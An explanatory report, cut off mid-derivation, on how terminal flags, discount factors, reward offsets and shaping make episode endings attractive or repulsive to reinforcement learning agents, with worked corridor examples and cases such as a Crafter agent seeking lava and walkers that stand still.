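# How terminal flags make episode ends attractive or repulsive to reinforcement learning agents

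## What a terminal flag tells a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives after each action. Many tasks run in episodes, such as one game of chess, one trip through a maze, or one drive until the car arrives or crashes. At the end of an episode, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, sends a terminal flag. The flag is a signal of 0 or 1, where 1 means that the current step was the last and that no reward follows it. The flag also determines how much an ending is worth to the agent, and this alone may make the agent seek or avoid endings.

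Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with its goal ten cells to the right and a pit two cells to the left. After each move, its reward is minus its distance from the goal. Falling into the pit ends the episode, and the penalties stop. Walking to the goal gives a total reward of −(9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = −45, while walking into the pit gives −(11 + 12) = −23. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore walks into the pit, and more training will not change this. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this behaviour in agents that learn to reach goals inside a simulator. If a terminal state is easier to reach than the goal, the agent may ignore the goal and go there to avoid further penalties. They call the region around such a state, from which the agent always heads for the terminal state, an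 absorbing region.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the terms needed to explain the 23 and the 45. At each step the agent is in a state (here, a cell of the corridor) and picks an action (left or right). It then receives a reward and enters the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with each reward's weight multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and for 0.84 if it needs 17. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. With γ = 1, the starting cell of the corridor has value −23 under the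 policy "always left" and −45 under "always right".

### The update target

The return from one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step, or G(t) = R(t+1) + γG(t+1). The last step of an episode has no later return, so Sutton and Barto define the return after it as 0.

Learning algorithms lean on the same recursion. An agent rarely waits for an episode to finish before it learns something. It keeps an estimate V of the value of each state, and after every step it uses its estimate for the next state in place of the rewards that would follow, a trick that goes by the name of bootstrapping. For each step the agent stores the state s, the action, the reward r, the next state s′ and the terminal flag d. It then moves V(s) part of the way towards this target:

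r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

When d = 0, the factor (1 − d) is 1, and the target is the reward r plus the discounted value the agent estimates for the next state, s′. When d = 1, the factor is 0, and the target is just r, whatever the agent's estimate for s′.

Suppose r = −1, γ = 0.9, and both V(s′) and the agent's current estimate V(s) are −8. If the terminal flag d is 0, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −8.2. If d is 1, the target is −1. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way to the target changes V(s) to −8.02 when d = 0 and to −7.3 when d = 1. The action, reward and next state are the same in both cases, so the flag alone determines whether the step looks slightly worse than expected or much better.

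The flag works the same way in the many algorithms that estimate the value of a state and action together, written Q(s, a). OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a tutorial on an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles, starts from the target r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′), where d is the flag and the maximum is over the next actions a′. When s′ is terminal, the tutorial says, the estimate should show that the agent gets no additional reward after the current state.

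The reward for the last step still counts. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on teaching fast driving, ends an episode when the car hits something and uses the collision indicator as the flag, so on the step that causes the crash the target equals that step's reward alone. The agent therefore estimates its return up to and including the first collision. A penalty for crashing counts in full if it arrives on that step, but any rewards or penalties the car might have received afterwards are left out.

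### Three ways to write the same ending

Programmers use a flag to mark the end of an episode. Theorists prefer tasks that never stop, because one set of equations then covers every case, so they represent an ending with an absorbing state, which leads only to itself. If the reward in that state is zero, both descriptions give the same total reward. In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent receives rewards of +1, +1 and +1, then enters the absorbing state and receives 0 at every step after that. The sum is 3 whether one stops counting after three steps or never stops. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in both cases.

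The flag gives the same target as an endless loop in an absorbing state z with reward 0. The value of z must satisfy V(z) = 0 + γV(z), and for any γ below 1 the only solution is V(z) = 0. Multiplying V(s′) by (1 − d) also gives zero at an ending. (For γ = 1, any value satisfies the equation, but V(z) is still zero because the return is a sum of zeros.) *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) defines d as 1 exactly when the next state is a terminal state that loops to itself with reward 0, and includes a lemma showing that the target with the flag has the correct expected value for every state and action.

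The third notation marks an ending through the discount factor, so it needs neither a flag nor an extra state. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount vary from one transition to another and sets it to 0 on the transition that ends the task. In its example, a chain of three states, every step gives a reward of −1, and stepping right from the third state finishes the task. With no other discounting, an agent that always goes right has values of −3, −2 and −1 in the three states. In the absorbing-state version, the last step leads to a fourth state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In White's version, the last step takes the agent back to the first state for another run, and the target is −1 + 0 × (−3) = −1, so the third state has the same value in both versions.

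White's version also shows that an ending belongs to a step rather than a state. If the zero discount were attached to the first state, every arrival there would count as an ending, and a step left from the second state would also score −1, as though moving backwards had finished the task.

Once the discount can vary, nothing restricts it to all or nothing. Suppose that a step ends the episode with probability β. With probability 1 − β the target is r + γV(s′), and with probability β it is r. The average is

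r + γ(1 − β)V(s′)

which is the old target with a probability where the flag used to be. In the numerical example above, a one-in-four chance of ending gives −1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × (−8) = −6.4, and that is indeed a quarter of −1 plus three quarters of −8.2. White uses the same conversion to turn a termination probability into a discount of 1 − β.

Ordinary discounting is a special case. Murphy points out that a constant γ amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. A reward k steps away then reaches the agent with probability γᵏ, the same weight that discounting gives it. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to assuming that the interaction lasts about two seconds on average.

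Papers and software libraries mix these notations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an outside observer, such as an uneasy passenger in a self-driving car, who may stop the agent at any step. The episode terminates with some probability at each step, and the agent then moves to a sink state with reward 0. If the agent's behavior never adds to the observer's displeasure, that probability stays constant and the model reduces to a task with an ordinary discount factor. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, environments in TensorFlow Agents return a discount factor at each step instead of the flag that other libraries return.

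A discount between 0 and 1 at a boundary can even be a deliberate choice. White tested this with a simulated taxi that loses 1 point per step, plus a small penalty for turning that doubles when a passenger is aboard. She split the trip in two at the pickup. With a discount of 0 there, the taxi learned to reach the passenger with as few turns as possible but ignored which way it would face afterwards, and the full trip scored −8. With a discount of 0.1, a tenth of the value after the pickup counted towards the value before it, so the taxi learned to approach from a better angle and the trip scored −7.7. This small gain came entirely from including some of the later value.

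### Zero is a value

A terminal flag sets the value of whatever follows the episode's end to zero. The learner therefore moves V(s) towards r + 0, just as it would if a long future had followed and its rewards had cancelled out exactly. If the flag meant only that the future was unknown, the learner would have to skip the update and leave V(s) unchanged.

Every other value in the task then depends on that number. Sutton and Barto treat a hole of golf as a task with a reward of −1 per stroke, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes left. The ball in the hole has value 0. Every position on the green has value −1, because one putt gives a reward of −1 and puts the ball in the hole. The tee has value −6 for a player who only putts. If they had given the ball in the hole a value of −4, the green would have value −5 and the tee −10.

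*Relative Value Learning* (2026) presents a method without such an anchor. It never estimates the value of a state, only the difference in value between two states. This works for ordinary steps without special treatment. At terminal states, the difference no longer has a well-defined target, so the derivation splits into four cases, according to which of two sampled steps ended an episode. When both did, the derivation relies on the definition that terminal states are worth zero, which comparing states could not establish by itself.

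*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) uses a different convention. It attaches rewards to states and defines the value of a terminal state as its own reward, so one ending may be worth more than another. The difference from the usual scheme is largely bookkeeping, since the same number could be included in the final step's reward r, with zero value afterward. But it makes clear that the designer has to choose what an ending is worth, and that setting only the flag means choosing zero. Whether zero is better or worse than continuing depends on the sign of the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected.

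### Truncation, world models and goal-seeking agents

An episode can also end by truncation, when something unrelated to the task, typically a time limit, stops it although it could have continued. In a sample environment from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an empty battery sets the termination flag, and reaching the maximum number of steps sets a separate truncation flag.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the widely used library of that name, illustrates the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed and angle that would put it into the wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which gives up some reward within the laps but makes for safer driving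 near the end. The target for a truncated step therefore keeps V(s′), as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo and colleagues, 2018) recommends for time limits that are not part of the task. For this reason, the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for Gymnasium users, writes the factor as (1 − terminated). Throughout this report, d stands for termination only, and code that also sets it to 1 at a time limit wrongly replaces V(s′) with zero.

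So far the flag has come from the environment, which determines when an episode ends. In many recent systems it comes from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state, the reward and the terminal flag. The one that Schiewer and colleagues use starts from a few steps of real experience and then runs on its own predictions, with each step feeding the next. Agents can train on these sequences, called imagined rollouts, without touching the real environment. Errors build up over a rollout, which according to Schiewer and colleagues limits useful rollouts to about 15 to 20 steps.

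Two kinds of agent train inside this world model. One maximises the environment's own reward. The other is rewarded for being close to a goal state chosen by a higher-level part of the system, for instance with a reward equal to minus the distance to that state. The agent in the corridor was the second kind. Inside the world model, the predicted probability that the episode ends replaces the terminal flag d in the target. If the model predicts a probability of one in four at the pit, the agent in the numerical example learns from a target of −6.4, whether or not the real environment would have ended the episode there.

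## Why the sign of the reward makes an ending attractive or repulsive

An agent one step away from an ending has a choice. It can take that step, collect the reward for it (call it r_end) and get nothing more. Or it can do something else, collect a reward r and find itself in a next state s′ with value V(s′). An agent that maximises its return therefore ends the episode when

r_end > r + γV(s′)

and carries on when the right-hand side is larger. The two sides are the update targets from the previous section, with the terminal flag at 1 on the left and at 0 on the right.

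In many tasks every step gives the same reward, as in a maze where each move has a reward of −1. The rewards r_end and r then cancel, so the choice depends on the sign of V(s′). The value after an ending is zero, so the ending is attractive if V(s′) is negative and repulsive if it is positive.

V(s′) sums all the rewards still ahead, so the sign of the next reward alone doesn't determine whether an exit is attractive. An agent may accept a long series of penalties to reach a large reward, and avoid every exit on the way. It may also collect positive rewards for most of an episode and then run out of them, after which an exit that used to be repulsive can become attractive.

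When the ending is several steps away, the agent has to compare two whole returns, including the rewards on the way to the ending.

### A pit three steps away

Suppose a corridor has a goal 20 steps to the agent's right and a pit 3 steps to its left. Both end the episode, and neither pays anything extra. In the earlier corridor the penalty depended on the distance to the goal, but here every step simply gives −1. A walk of T steps then returns

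−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, reaching the pit in three steps gives a return of −(1 − 0.9703)/(1 − 0.99) = −2.97. Reaching the goal in 20 steps gives −(1 − 0.8179)/(1 − 0.99) = −18.2, which is more than 15 points lower. Walking up and down forever is the worst option, with a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

Changing the sign of the reward reverses the order:

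| Reward per step | Pit after 3 steps | Goal after 20 steps | No ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.97 | −18.2 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 2.97 | 18.2 | 100 |

With +1 per step, the agent does best by pacing the corridor forever and reaching neither the goal nor the pit, as the last column shows. It prefers the goal to the pit only because the goal is farther away, and it would prefer the pit if the two swapped places. An extra reward at the goal would distinguish the two by more than distance, provided it is large enough for the given γ.

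Designers often use this effect on purpose. Sutton and Barto note that a robot learning to escape from a maze often gets −1 for every step until it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, they suggest +1 for every step without a failure, so the agent keeps the pole up as long as it can. Both designs are sound because the maze task ends only when the robot escapes, and the pole-balancing task ends only when the agent fails. A designer would need to reconsider these rewards if the maze had a pit or if pole-balancing also stopped once the agent had done well enough.

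### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds the same number c to every reward. An episode of T steps then gains c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c, which is

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

or simply cT when γ = 1. Two episodes of equal length gain the same amount, so the better one stays better. If their lengths differ, a positive c favours the longer episode and a negative c favours the shorter one. A task that never ends gains c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does.

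Sutton and Barto cover this in a pair of exercises. One uses a small grid in which the agent moves about forever. The agent earns +10 for leaving one special cell, +5 for leaving another, −1 for bumping into the edge and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Only the intervals between these rewards matter, not their signs. Subtracting 10 from every reward leaves none of them positive and lowers the value of every cell by 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The best cell drops from 24.4 to −75.6, but the best policy stays the same. (A large constant can still slow learning in practice, since the agent has to learn the offset too.) Ending the episode would be worth 0, which is much better than −75.6, but no action in this grid ends it.

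By the formula, adding a constant to every reward can change an episodic task such as a maze, which is the case in the companion exercise. Pole-balancing shows the difference, since Sutton and Barto describe it as both an episodic and a continuing task. In the episodic version, each step gives a reward of +1. Subtracting 2 makes each reward −1, so the agent does best to drop the pole at once. In the continuing version, a failure gives −1 and every other step gives 0, and after a failure the pole is set upright and the task goes on. Subtracting 2 changes these rewards to −3 and −2. A failure is still one point worse than any other step, so the agent still puts it off as long as possible.

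The two versions differ because, in the episodic task, the designer adds the constant c to every reward except that of the absorbing state representing the ending, which stays at zero. If the designer added c there too, the ending would be worth c/(1 − γ) instead of zero, every episode would gain the same amount, and the constant would be harmless again.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but episodic tasks often do not. If the reward is learned from data that do not determine the constant, such as comparisons between equally long clips of behaviour, an arbitrary offset may decide whether the agent learns to seek or avoid the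 end of an episode. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) avoids this problem by adding zero-reward absorbing transitions after each ending. The sign of the reward causes a similar problem in imitation learning. In the experiments of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with always-positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and failed the task.

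### Agents that seek the ending

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each one in an episode. It also receives 0.1 for each health point it gains and −0.1 for each one it loses. Health has a maximum of 9 and declines when food, water or energy runs out. The episode ends when health reaches zero or when the agent walks into lava. There is no penalty for walking into lava.

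Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in this game with proximal policy optimization (PPO) at γ = 0.99. They recorded 10,000 episodes from the checkpoint at 10 billion training steps, and 69% ended in lava. Among episodes in which the agent had collected a diamond, 78% ended in lava.

Each achievement gives a reward only once, so the agent gradually runs out of achievements to collect. The value estimates of Naderi and colleagues' agent start high and fall to near zero as the episode goes on. The remaining rewards come from changes in health, but an agent at full health has to lose a point before it can gain one. If it loses a point now and regains it ten steps later, the return is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Starvation lowers the return much more, by up to 0.9 for nine lost points. Ending the episode gives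 a return of exactly zero, which is better than either outcome.

Just before the agent entered the lava, its estimate of V was negative in 71.8% of cases. V is relevant because it averages over everything the agent might do next, including stepping into the lava, which is worth zero. A negative average therefore means that the other actions are together worth less than zero, so the preference rule favours the lava. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, while health was still full in 57.2%, so the agent often left shortly before the losses would have begun. The paper calls states with negative value "depressed states", but the arithmetic explains the behaviour without any psychology. The remaining 28% of entries fit less well, since the agent had nothing to gain from leaving by its own estimate, and some of them may have been accidents.

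In Crafter the living penalty arises late in the episode. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) encountered one that was present from the first step, although they wanted agents to avoid dangerous endings. They worked in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where the agent has to reach a goal within 150 steps and a dangerous ending stops the episode without a penalty. To make up for the missing penalty, they added a "fear" reward, which is negative when the agent's surroundings resemble stored examples of danger.

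One form of the fear reward, from earlier work, compares a single image with the stored ones. It never quite reaches zero, so it penalizes the agent at every step. Over five runs of 1,000 episodes each, episodes lasted 115.1 steps on average without any fear reward and 60.8 with the single-image version. The fear reward added up to −29.6 per episode, or about −0.49 per step. Agents with access to a ready-made optimal policy earn about 0.77 per episode in Sidewalk, so two steps of the fear penalty outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the penalty approximates a living cost and makes it optimal for the agent to go to the terminal condition, even if it has found the goal.

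The paper's own method compares a short sequence of images and applies the penalty only when the resemblance passes a threshold. With a middle threshold, the penalty averaged 0.03 per step and episodes lasted 135.4 steps, longer than with no penalty. The placement of a penalty therefore matters as much as its sign. A penalty that falls mainly on the steps leading into danger lowers the return from ending the episode, so the agent keeps away from the danger. If the penalty falls on every step, longer episodes accumulate more of it, and the agent learns to end them early.

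### Agents that avoid the ending

The best-known example of a program avoiding the end of a game did not involve reinforcement learning. Playfun, from 2013, plays games for an old Nintendo console. A companion program uses a recording of a human player to find which numbers in the console's memory tend to rise as the game goes well, and playfun then searches for button presses that make those numbers rise. In Tetris, the player stacks falling blocks and loses when the stack reaches the top. Playfun plays it very badly, but just before the block that would have lost the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

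Its behaviour in another game, Bubble Bobble, helps to explain why. There playfun wasted its first lives, since dying only moved the character back to a corner of the screen, but it played carefully on the last one. When every sequence it found scored badly, it paused the game for about a thousand frames until the search found a good one, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Some of the console's counters keep running during a pause, so a paused game probably scores as slight progress. This matches the last column of the corridor table, where the agent keeps receiving a small positive reward until the game ends. In Tetris the search never found a good sequence, so playfun left the game paused.

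Robots that learn to walk do something similar by standing still. Their designers commonly add a survival bonus, a positive reward for every time step on which the robot has not fallen. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a controlled test of bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. The final test scores excluded the bonus to keep the comparison fair. A bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, even a basic gait was too hard for the agent to discover. With a bonus of 5, the walker learned to balance but never took a step forward.

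A simple model shows how the size of the bonus can have this effect. Suppose the walker receives a bonus b on every step and an extra reward f whenever it moves forward, but each forward step carries a probability p of falling. Standing still forever is worth b/(1 − γ). Walking is worth (b + f)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because each step ends the episode with probability p. Walking is better only if

p < f(1 − γ)/(γb)

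With γ = 0.99 and f = 1, a bonus of 1 makes walking better than standing still once the walker falls less than once in 99 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than once in 495 steps. A walker that never falls should walk under any bonus, since it collects both b and f. But the larger the bonus, the steadier the gait must be before walking is the better choice, and an agent that stands still gets no practice at walking.

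*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports the same standstill on much harder terrain. It describes a controller for a legged robot that crosses stepping stones and balance beams. The main reward is an exponential function of how closely the robot follows a commanded velocity, so it stays positive however slowly the robot moves. On the hardest terrain, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling.

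In an invented example, a robot earns a reward of 0.1 per step for halting and 1 per step for moving on after a successful crossing. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 10 for halting permanently and 100 for reaching the far side. A robot that falls in 95% of its attempts can expect a return of about 5 from trying, so it stops. If it fell in only 80%, it could expect 20 and should attempt the crossing, but it won't improve that much without trying. *Light-Loco-Parkour* addressed this by adding a bonus for any forward speed within a loose band around the commanded speed, which a robot keeps if it slows down to climb but loses if it stops.

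### Optimal endings and failures of exploration

Standing in front of a beam is a robot's best policy only if it cannot learn to cross. Whether ending an episode early is a good policy likewise depends on what the agent could learn to do. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, recounts a case that went viral in China. In a simple game, an AI wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf ran into the rock and ended its life. Many Chinese readers recognised their own burnout in the story.

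Hitting the rock was a mistake under the game's scoring. An immediate crash gives the wolf −1 point, while catching a sheep even after 100 seconds gives it 10 − 10 = 0. But a wolf that rarely catches anything can score better by crashing. A 20-second chase loses 2 points, so it beats an immediate crash only when the wolf's chance of success is above one in ten. One of the game's designers said the main problem was too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training.

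The value V(s′) in the preference rule depends on the agent's policy, which is poor early in training. Ending the episode is optimal if it gives more reward than the best possible policy could collect by continuing. If it gives more than the current policy would collect but less than the best policy could, the agent prefers to end only because it has not explored enough. More training can correct this mistake, but if ending is optimal, training makes the agent more likely to end the episode.

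The corridor can show this failure too. If the goal gives a reward of 50, each step still gives −1 and, for simplicity, there is no discounting, then walking straight to the goal returns 50 − 20 = 30 and walking straight into the pit returns −3, so the agent should turn right. However, an untrained agent that steps left or right at random falls into the pit in 20 out of 23 episodes, and its episodes last 60 steps on average. Its mean return is 50 × 3/23 − 60, or about −53, which is far worse than the −3 for walking straight into the pit.

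Suppose the agent now calculates the value of every cell under random walking and then always moves to the better neighbour. It heads for the pit from the ten cells nearest the pit, including its starting cell, and for the goal from all the others. If it recalculates the values under this new policy, the cell on the pit side of the border becomes one from which it heads for the goal, and after eight such rounds the same is true of its starting cell. But the agent needs experience of the middle of the corridor to correct its policy this way. An agent that begins every episode three steps from the pit and always walks left never gets there, so its error can last indefinitely.

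Weak exploration and the constant penalty both played a part in the fear experiments. PPO explores weakly and never found the goal in Sidewalk without a fear reward, so an early ending there doesn't show that the agent preferred to end the episode. The constant penalty of half a point per step would make leaving the better choice even for an agent that knew the way to the goal. The difference between 115.1 and 60.8 steps can be attributed to the fear reward, because the same weakly exploring algorithm produced both figures.

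Crafter is also a mixture. The agent failed to collect the diamond in 65% of episodes, and 64.2% of those still ended in lava, with at least one point of reward uncollected. With more training, the agent collected more of this reward. Between 10 billion and 100 billion steps, the training logs show that the share of episodes in which it collected a diamond rose from 30.5% to 41.7%, and the share in which it ate a ripe plant, another difficult achievement, rose from 20.3% to 52.8%.

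Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death by lava. It stopped ending its episodes this way and did significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This was a single training run, and the penalty would also have taught the agent to avoid accidental deaths, but the result suggests that many of the earlier exits were premature. Under the original rewards, though, an agent at full health with all 22 achievements can do no better than walk into the lava.

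## How discounting, terminal rewards and shaping change the value of an ending

A penalty of 2 for dying stopped the second Crafter agent from seeking the lava. The size of the penalty needed depends on the other rewards, the distances and the discount factor. For the corridor, a short calculation gives the smallest penalty that works.

Each step there costs 1, the pit is 3 steps to the left and the goal is 20 steps to the right. With no other rewards, the agent walks into the pit. Suppose the designer adds a bonus B for reaching the goal. The bonus arrives on the 20th step, so it has a weight of γ^19, and the agent turns right when

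γ^19 B > γ^3 + γ^4 + … + γ^19

The right-hand side is the discounted cost of the 17 extra steps. If the designer instead adds a penalty P for falling into the pit, it arrives on the third step, and the condition becomes

γ^2 P > γ^3 + γ^4 + … + γ^19

Without discounting, both thresholds are 17. A lower γ moves them apart:

| γ | Goal bonus needed | Pit penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
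| 0.95 | 26.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 7.5 |

Discounting shrinks the goal bonus more than the step penalties it has to offset, because the bonus comes after them. It shrinks the pit penalty less than the step penalties it has to outweigh, because the pit penalty comes first. The difference becomes extreme when the goal is far away. If the goal is 40 steps away and γ is 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 435, while a pit penalty of 8.8 is enough. A pit penalty of γ/(1 − γ) = 9 is enough at any distance, because an agent with γ = 0.9 would then rather walk forever than fall in.

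Discounting affects repulsive endings differently. Suppose an agent beside its goal receives +1 for every step it stays there, while entering the goal gives a one-time bonus b and ends the episode. Staying forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the agent enters only if b is larger than that. The threshold is 100 for γ = 0.99, 20 for γ = 0.95 and 10 for γ = 0.9. Lowering γ therefore reduces the goal bonus needed to stop loitering, but increases the bonus needed to make the goal more attractive than a pit. A corridor with both problems needs a bonus of roughly 100 at γ = 0.99, 26 at γ = 0.95 and 45 at γ = 0.9.

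### Penalties that arrive late

The falling values in the pit penalty column depend on the agent being able to turn back until the last step. Often it can't, and a robot on an icy slope, for example, may be certain to fall long before it does. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that in such cases, under its assumptions, there is always a finite penalty above which every policy that maximises the penalised return is safe and is also the best of the safe policies. This threshold depends on the reward function and the discount rate, and it grows exponentially with the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the failure. An agent that discounts heavily may therefore need an extremely large penalty.

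Suppose the robot gets +1 for stepping onto the slope, then slides for 30 steps with no reward and falls, while staying off the slope gives it 0. The penalty for the fall is discounted by γ^30, so to keep the robot off the slope, the penalty has to exceed 1/γ^30, which is 1.35 for γ = 0.99 and 23.6 for γ = 0.9. In the corridor, the same reduction in γ halved the necessary penalty.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) define the subjective discount as the lowest value to which the discount factor γ can fall while a given set of rewards still makes the intended policy optimal. With a goal bonus of 30, for example, the corridor agent heads for the goal from its starting cell only when γ is above about 0.94. Sowerby and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where the agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. They drew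 about 10 million random reward functions, and only 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. Among those, a low subjective discount was a reliable sign of fast learning.

They then wrote a program that searches for the rewards directly. The textbook version of this grid has a step penalty of 0.04, a goal reward of 1 and a lava penalty of 1. The program returned a step penalty of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and the same lava penalty, which now equals the penalty for about 45 steps instead of 25. In 100,000 steps of training, the learner's preferred action matched the intended one 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old ones.

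Dropping the step penalty would stop the pit from being attractive, but the penalty also helps an agent to learn. On a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95, Sowerby and colleagues measured the gap in value between the right action and the wrong one. It was 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step. They also cite an older analysis showing that, if all value estimates start at zero, the time to learn with a goal reward alone can grow exponentially with the number of states. With step penalties, the agent turns away from actions it has already tried, and learning takes polynomial time. The chain has no pit, so the penalty cannot draw the agent into one there.

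When each state on the chain could have its own reward, the program assigned negative rewards to all the states before the goal. Sowerby and colleagues explain that positive rewards might have recreated the loitering problem by making the agent prefer those states to the goal.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

Murphy interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, which explains the threshold for loitering. With γ = 0.99, the agent behaves as if it had an average of 100 steps left, each worth +1, so it won't end the episode for a reward below 100. With γ = 0.9, it behaves as if it had only ten steps left, and the threshold falls to 10. A low γ makes an ending less repulsive because the agent acts as though the episode would soon end anyway.

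Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, develop this reading with an idea from economics. Ordinary discounting, with γ = e^(−λ), suits an agent that faces a known, constant hazard rate λ, the risk of dying per unit of time. If the agent doesn't know λ, it has to average the survival probability e^(−λt) over the possible values of λ, and the resulting discount is no longer exponential. With one natural prior for λ, an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving until t is 1/(1 + kt). This is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists have measured in people, rats and pigeons.

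Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and then very slowly. The loitering reward becomes 1 + 1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + …, which grows without limit, so no finite entry bonus beats loitering forever. This happens because hyperbolic discounting allows for the possibility that the world is almost free of risk. In practice, Fedus and colleagues approximate the hyperbolic curve by combining value estimates that the agent learns with several values of γ. If each γ is below 1, the estimated value of loitering is finite, though it may be large.

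An agent cannot influence a constant risk of ending, but when the discount depends on the state, it can seek out states where the discount is low. In the versions of White's taxi described earlier, the low discount applied only to the step on which the taxi picks up its passenger. White also tried a discount of zero for the state of being at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. The taxi picked up the passenger, left the platform, turned round and drove back, over and over, and never completed the trip. Driving on to the destination meant a long series of penalties, while going back to the platform gave a return of −2.6 because the zero discount cut off all later penalties. The platform attracted the taxi just as the pit attracts the agent in the corridor, even though no episode ended there.

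A designer can also use state-dependent discounting to remove the preference for early rewards. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) studies tasks written as logical formulas, such as "visit the yellow zone and the red zone in turn forever, and never enter the blue one". A small state machine tracks progress, and the agent fulfils the task if it visits one of the machine's accepting states infinitely often. If the agent enters the blue zone, the machine moves to a sink state, from which the agent can no longer succeed.

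The obvious reward, 1 for every visit to an accepting state with ordinary discounting, can make an agent prefer a risky action to one that is certain to succeed. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, action A always leads to an accepting state that the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits on every step, and otherwise to the sink. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) = 50.25. If α is 0.6, B is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) = 60, so the agent chooses B and accepts a 40% chance of permanent failure to collect rewards twice as often.

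Their remedy, eventual discounting, multiplies the weight by γ only when the agent is in an accepting state, so the time between visits no longer reduces the value of later ones. A is now worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 100 and B is still worth 60, so the agent chooses A. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of success is within 2 ln(1/γ) × O of the best possible, where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that eventually fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.1.

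In the corridor, with the goal as the accepting state and the pit as the sink, this method would make the goal worth the same from 20 steps away as from 400, and the pit worth nothing. But the agent would have no reason to hurry, because it would get the same return for arriving after 20 steps as after 20,000. The method suits tasks in which only eventual success counts.

### Shaping and the potential of a terminal state

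Designers often add small rewards along the way to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Careless shaping may create loitering, for instance if the agent earns something each time it enters a promising area and loses nothing when it leaves. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), describes a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. On a step from s to s′ the agent receives the extra reward

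F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

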